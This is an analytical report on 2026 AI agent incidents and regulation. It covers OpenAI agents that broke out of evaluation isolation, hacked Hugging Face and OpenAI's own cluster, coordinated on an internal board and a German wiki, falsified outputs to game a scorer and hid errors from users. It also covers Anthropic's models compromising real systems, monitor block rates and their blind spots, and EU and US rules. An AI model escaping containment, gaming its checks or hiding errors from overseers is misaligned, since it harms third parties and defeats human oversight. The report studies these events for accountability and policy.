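In September, Anthropic published figures for its own agents, alongside its estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor, which checks every action before it happens, examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000. An offline monitor then reads the records and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems review the flagged transcripts, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week go to a person.

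Anthropic concluded that individual agents rarely misbehave. The block rate gives only limited support for this, because it counts the bad actions the monitor stopped, not all those the agents attempted. At one block per 47,000 decisions, a billion decisions produce about 21,000 blocks. If all of these were justified and the monitor catches 90 per cent of bad actions, the agents attempted about 24,000 and about 2,400 got through. If it catches 10 per cent, they attempted about 213,000 and more than 190,000 got through. The block rate would be the same in both cases. Some of the blocks were presumably false alarms, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

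The rate also depends on what the developer counts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent a severe case of overstating success. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Two per cent is a thousand times Anthropic's 0.002 per cent. But if each session involved 1,000 decisions and each bad session contained one bad decision, 2 per cent of sessions would be one decision in 50,000, which is also 0.002 per cent. The two studies covered different agents and different faults, so they neither confirm nor contradict each other.

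A developer can estimate how much its monitor misses by planting known bad actions among the real ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers tests of the company's offline monitoring. If developers published the share of planted actions caught alongside each block rate, outsiders could estimate how many bad actions get through.

The 50 cases a week that reach people are an even poorer measure of misbehaviour, because the number probably depends on how much staff have time to read. If serious misbehaviour doubled, staff might still read 50 cases. Help Net Security put the weekly number at about 30 summaries in June.

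### Computing spent on safety

Anthropic also reported that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The share was about 12 per cent within the part of that research that AI systems drove, according to Mint and to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

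The second figure is the share of AI-driven research computing that went to safety, which is twice safety's share of all research computing. It does not show how much of Anthropic's research computing AI systems drove. Some reports misstate the figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research computing that AI-driven work used, which would mean that AI systems drove only about an eighth of the total.

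Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so 6 per cent is a cautious estimate. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training large models, so a small share of computing could still support a large share of the staff. However, the figure covers a single week, which is a small sample. That week ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic's priorities changed afterwards.

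No other developer is known to have published a comparable share. OpenAI said by June that it monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic and reviewed it about 30 minutes after a session. An agent can do damage in that time. OpenAI's 20 per cent figure for monitoring is a share of the computing it monitors, not of all its research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI spends more on safety than Anthropic does.

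Srikumar and Nguyen report that Google DeepMind published a plan in June for monitoring its own agents and warned that containing them would become increasingly costly. In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not known to have released figures like Anthropic's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

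In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that protect customers because it wanted to measure its models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another.

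The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and at least some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks got around the isolation and started a message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within four hours they had a method for producing the right flag without solving the task.

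After reading online about how ExploitGym works, the agents reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. They also used accounts at four other online services. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to the network of OpenAI, which was supposed to be containing them, and gained unauthorised administrator access to a research cluster.

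Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, accounted for roughly 5 per cent, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

### Ten weeks or a few days

In some accounts the incident lasted a few days in July, and in others it lasted ten weeks. OpenAI's timeline shows that the accounts differ because they use different start and end dates.

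| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents working on ExploitGym start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
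| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's disclosure came ten weeks after the first message. The attack on Hugging Face itself consisted of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The longer period is more useful for judging OpenAI's oversight because it includes the warnings that the company missed.

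Accounts also differ on who discovered the attack. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) says that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face weeks later. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. OpenAI's more detailed timeline shows that it made the connection nine days after the attack began. By then, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intruder, told the public and contacted the FBI.

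### Why nobody stopped the agents

OpenAI had the means to catch the agents earlier. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff who handled the 5 July outage also didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in late May. They repaired the damaged service, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

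Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes the Harvard researcher Stephen Casper, who was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, said the testing itself was normal and that what had changed was the models' ability. This partly defends OpenAI, but a company that tests whether models can break into computers has more reason than most to expect that they might.

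METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, published their investigation on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators said they had noted anything important that it removed.

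The investigation is good evidence about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It doesn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its planned fixes would work, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave those questions out. The only detailed public account of the warnings OpenAI missed is therefore its own. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost nothing about what its employees were thinking, which readers would need to know to judge why the May warning went no further.

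### The German wiki

Agents had also been using an outside website, DseWiki, a German site for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From May, agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. About half of the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

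Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that when a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages and carried on. This is a modest form of persistence. The agents preserved something they used after a person had tried to remove it, though they didn't copy themselves.

Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout* (The Indian Express) that company officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet, and that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because this was not a security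 incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

OpenAI's distinction is defensible in one respect, since anyone could edit the site and the agents may not have broken into anything. But Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London described the activity as a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes. The wiki would still have mattered to readers of OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face, because it showed that OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet and were coordinating there in the same month as the first messages inside the company.

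### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs for similar cases. On 30 July it announced that three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a search of 481 million transcripts in September brought the total to four incidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which Axios identifies as the security firm Irregular.

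Unlike in OpenAI's incidents, the models didn't have to break out, because misconfigured tests had left them online in what Anthropic had told them was an offline simulation. Anthropic said that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape in any of the cases. A model that attacks a real company's website because it has been told the company is fictional is less worrying than one that works its way out of isolation.

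Anthropic's oversight looks no better, though. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs. A monitor that compared a test's actual connections with its intended ones might have stopped the first attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating these incidents too.

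### Regular reports of unexpected behaviour

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. An incident can qualify without causing harm, and employees can report incidents for investigation. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* points out that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them.

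Several of the six cases involved models extending their reach in small ways. One found a programming key online and used it without permission, then made up the figures it had failed to find. Another solved a problem correctly but uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web source. In two cases agents improvised ways to communicate. GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote notes telling itself to hide errors from users. OpenAI said models often followed such instructions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

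OpenAI warned that the six cases are not a complete list and don't show how often its models misbehave. Anthropic's block rate has the opposite weakness, because it gives a frequency without describing what the monitor blocked. If a developer published both case descriptions and frequencies for the same agents over the same period, outsiders could see whether the serious cases were becoming more common.

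### Seeking power or finishing a task

Commentators disagree about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that they had not. He said OpenAI had asked for a solution and the agents had found one by cheating. OpenAI's first statement similarly described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

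The findings from METR and Redwood mostly support Woodward on motive. The agents' written reasoning usually connected the attack to passing ExploitGym and rarely suggested that they meant to deceive people. The agents did experiment with falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified output, but these were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer.

OpenAI's August account complicates this reading. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that the work had "diverged" from the original exercise. The collecting is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the agents were gathering general-purpose resources before deciding how to use them.

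This was power-seeking by the definition given earlier, whatever the agents' motive. No published evidence shows that they valued access for its own sake or had plans beyond the evaluation. Woodward and Hobbhahn can therefore both be right, and their disagreement matters little to a company whose servers an agent has taken over.

Some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and left. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted an instruction to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Limits that rely on an agent's own judgement are weaker when agents can talk to each other, because one agent that disregards a rule can persuade others to do the same.

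Motive matters more for choosing a remedy. If the agents were only stuck on impossible tasks, OpenAI could remove those tasks and teach its models to stop. It is doing some of this by rewarding models that identify a broken task or ask for help. But OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems for ways to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training then reinforced them. This suggests a general tendency that repairing one benchmark would not remove.

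OpenAI found that the agents behind the attack rarely gave up and used an exceptional amount of reasoning. Customers pay for the same persistence when they want an agent to work on a difficult job for hours. Developers have to train models to persist at a task while respecting its limits. It is easier to measure whether an agent finished a task than whether it stayed within its permissions, so training could easily reward finishing the task at the expense of respecting those permissions.

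### What the companies gave up

OpenAI gave up research time after the incident. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited version of this use fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately, starting with safety research. It also locked away the prototype, paused some training for two weeks in August, and held back its largest planned run, as described earlier.

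This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's explanations of the pause are not entirely consistent. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, and also cited Astra's possible hacking ability, but in September it presented the pause as a response to the incident. The incident and the concern about Astra probably both contributed, since the attack had shown what a model could do in a poorly monitored environment and Astra was more capable.

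The effect on sales is harder to find. The prototype was never going to be a product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that Astra's release might slip, but OpenAI had not announced a date and released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI says the new controls brought great cost and delay to frontier research, but it hasn't given a dollar figure or said how long they delayed Astra.

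The lasting changes may matter more than the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work. This comes close to meeting two of the tests set out at the start of this report, because OpenAI has set a limit in advance and told staff to act on it. Outsiders would know more if OpenAI published how often staff have paused a run. Neither the new rules nor OpenAI's safety policy limits what customers can let their agents access or spend.

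Apart from the evaluations and training environments it had suspended, Anthropic gave up less at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on 14 August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. It later postponed a training run, but Amodei said this was not a response to any incident. Anthropic also had less to explain, since its models had not broken out of isolation. Still, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR found the company was speeding up.

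OpenAI had reasons besides safety to slow down. Several senior staff who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Skilled staff are expensive to replace, so keeping them may have offset some of the cost of the pause.

Freedman expected the length of such pauses to depend partly on market pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than stop for a fixed period. Under that approach, the length of a pause depends heavily on who decides when the standards have been met. OpenAI briefed its Safety and Security Committee and told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, but no outside body is known to have helped decide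 when training could resume.

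## What laws and outside evaluators require

OpenAI decided for itself how long its August pause should last, and its rivals could keep training in the meantime. A legal duty would change both. Every developer selling in the same market has to obey it, so a careful developer falls less far behind, as with the rule requiring full safety in the race model. A legal duty also penalizes neglect if someone enforces it.

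A fine deters a developer from neglecting a duty only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the neglect saves. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $5 billion and was worth $1 billion to shareholders, so skipping it saved them a net $4 billion. If a regulator had a 50% chance of catching the developer, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. Smaller fines can enforce cheaper duties, such as reporting an accident, and the American state laws mostly impose duties of that kind.

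### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Most large developers comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance with the Act another way.

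Signatories must assess four risks for every model the Code covers, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. Developers must also consider a model's access to tools and computing power, how closely people supervise it, and how many businesses and individuals use it. These factors measure granted reach, and none of the company policies described earlier covers them as fully.

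But the Code doesn't cap any of them. Each developer defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable, decides which are acceptable, and may proceed only if the risk meets its own criteria. It must also reassess a model that gains new tools, or whose use changes, if the change seriously undermines the original safety argument. Ten thousand higher card limits might trigger a reassessment, but only if the developer was adding them up, since one manufacturer's higher limit would not be enough.

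The AI Office gets much more information than the public. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must send a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, with test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report must also describe how the developer uses the model to build or oversee other models, and its plans for the next six months. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a cybersecurity breach.

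The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks as the preferred first step.

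The European Commission sent the first formal requests for information in late August, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It is not known to have fined anyone under these rules.

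Both companies had told the Commission about the attacks before the public learned of them, The Financial Express reported. OpenAI's handling of the German wiki is harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI made it. According to the article, none of the deadlines clearly applies when agents misbehave without causing measurable damage. No deadline would clearly apply to the purchasing agent's unapproved credit account either.

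A larger dispute is whether the Act covers testing. The Act exempts research, and OpenAI never released the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

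The Commission may have a simpler case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for a small part of the attack, because customers could already use it. The Code's signatories also agreed to assess risks throughout development, including before release. Whether the Act applies during training and testing matters because the worst known cases of unauthorised reach happened at those stages, when developers have the fewest safeguards in place.

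The Commission may also lack the staff to follow all this. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, but Soares reports that it had 38 in July. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make it less dependent on what developers report.

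### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and, in the wording METR reproduces, "write, implement, comply with" it. A voluntary promise becomes legally binding once a developer includes it in its framework, but a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

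SB 53 also covers models that only the developer's staff use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement is useful because a developer can give its own research agents extensive access long before it has a product to sell.

The law's definition of an incident is much narrower. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and is not known to have caused anywhere near $1 billion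 in damage, the amount the law treats as catastrophic. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the state exempts those reports from public records requests (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

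California's strongest action so far relies on broader law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's published reports do not establish whether this allegation is true. If the case goes ahead, the state could obtain internal documents showing whether commercial pressure affected how OpenAI ran its tests, which would be far better evidence than anything now public.

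California is suing a company that helps fund the state. AI companies there raised $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought its definitions and duties close to those in California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The stronger version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its maximum fines were ten times as large.

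### What the penalties amount to

Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. The last column shows how long a company with that revenue would need to take in as much as the maximum penalty.

| Law | Loss of control | Internal use | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | One of four risks to assess for every covered model | Described in the report to the AI Office | 3% of annual turnover, or about $2 billion | 11 days |
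| California's SB 53 | Reportable if someone is hurt | Summary normally every three months | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 23 minutes for $3 million |

Penalties for several violations could add up to more. The European figure may be too high for now, because the Commission bases fines on the previous year's turnover, which is lower for a fast-growing company. In any case, $2 billion is well short of the $8 billion needed to make shareholders in the example want the safeguard.

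The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat. If a developer of this size earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market for three months would cost it $3.4 billion. The American state fines are too small to affect release decisions, but they may still encourage honest paperwork, since a penalty would embarrass the company and help anyone suing it.

None of these laws requires investors to do anything, so a fund can own a tenth of a developer without asking what the developer's AI agents can access.

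### Washington and Beijing

The US federal government has acted mainly through the president. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and kept them off the market until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

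Neither measure is known to have addressed what an AI system might take for itself. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so the June order served to prevent misuse by people. The framework's tests may include autonomy, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The order also lacked the main advantage of a general rule, which is that it binds all competitors equally. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best models while its competitors kept selling theirs.

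Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block particular models but sets no general safety standards for all developers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability provision comes closest to a rule on unauthorised reach. The bill could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI.

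China's newest draft rules mainly concern exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, so it would do little to limit what Chinese agents can reach. Draft rules from December 2025 dealt more directly with influence over people. They would have required companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours and barred companies from designing the chatbots to be addictive. In November China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system but gave few details.

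### Who the outside evaluators are

A regulator with a few dozen specialists needs other people to test models, and the developers usually decide how much those people see.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary, often before release | Its own findings, sometimes weeks after release |
| METR | Mainly donors, with free use of developers' models | Internal data and staff interviews, for limited periods | Its own reports, after the company removes confidential material |
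| Irregular | Developers that buy its security tests | Models before release | Its own summaries |
| EU AI Office | European taxpayers | Can demand it by law | Limited by the duty to protect trade secrets |

Each arrangement has a weakness. Irregular's customers are the companies whose models it tests, so it has a commercial reason to please them. A company that disliked METR's findings could deny it further access. The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill. The AI Office doesn't, but it has not yet shown that it can test the strongest models itself.

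The EU's Code has the most detailed rules on outside evaluators' access to models. Once a model is on the market, developers that have signed the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, which could exclude a firm that gets most of its income from developers' fees. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Before release, it must bring in outside evaluators or justify not doing so.

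SB 53 does not require independent audits. According to CalMatters' record, an earlier draft would have required them annually from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The main public result at Anthropic is METR's October study of the company's research. Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from that study.

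OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research in for six days before Altman made this promise. It later dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved one researcher's contact with METR. The dismissals may make its remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

It isn't clear whether evaluators at either company now have the standing access that Amodei described. Neither company is known to have published terms showing whether evaluators can choose what to examine, see a model before staff start using it, or publish a finding that management dislikes. Evaluators on a short visit can establish what happened in an incident, but they are much less likely to notice that monitoring has slowly weakened or that agents have gained more permissions over several months.

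Evaluators can create opportunities for unauthorised reach as well as detect it, so more access would not remove every problem. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests that an outside partner had built.

### How companies shape the rules

Developers have a reason to seek weak rules, and the final laws are weaker than the drafts. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the safety and liability provisions of SB 53. Companies also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

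Anthropic's legislative proposal shows that a company can support regulation and still try to limit it. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

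The reply addressed the state laws but not the other two complaints. The more serious of these concerns the test for blocking a model, because a government might not be able to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent it. Anthropic could reasonably worry that officials would block models for political reasons, since two of its own had just been withdrawn. A court could guard against that under a less demanding standard of proof.

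OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law, in 2024. After the Hugging Face attack, however, it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The proposal would fill the gap that Wiener regrets. It would cost OpenAI little, because the company had already adopted similar monitoring, while rivals that had not would have to pay for it. OpenAI's request is self-interested, but binding rules are supposed to work this way, since a developer that has paid for a precaution gains when its rivals must pay for it too.

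Companies also influence rules through expertise. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, has 12 co-authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee who became one of the company's executives. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few people know the subject, but they are a reason for regulators to hire more experts of their own.

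Critics also argue that regulation protects large firms, since the cost of compliance is partly fixed. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year would take 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but 4 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million. This objection is fair against a rule that applies to everyone, but weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt developers below that revenue from their main duties, and against the EU's Code, which allows small companies to file simpler reports.

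The EU may need to adjust its rules as computing gets cheaper. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter meant the chapter to cover only five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years. The objection would also be much stronger against a system like the MONITOR Act's, in which a small developer might run out of money while waiting for approval.
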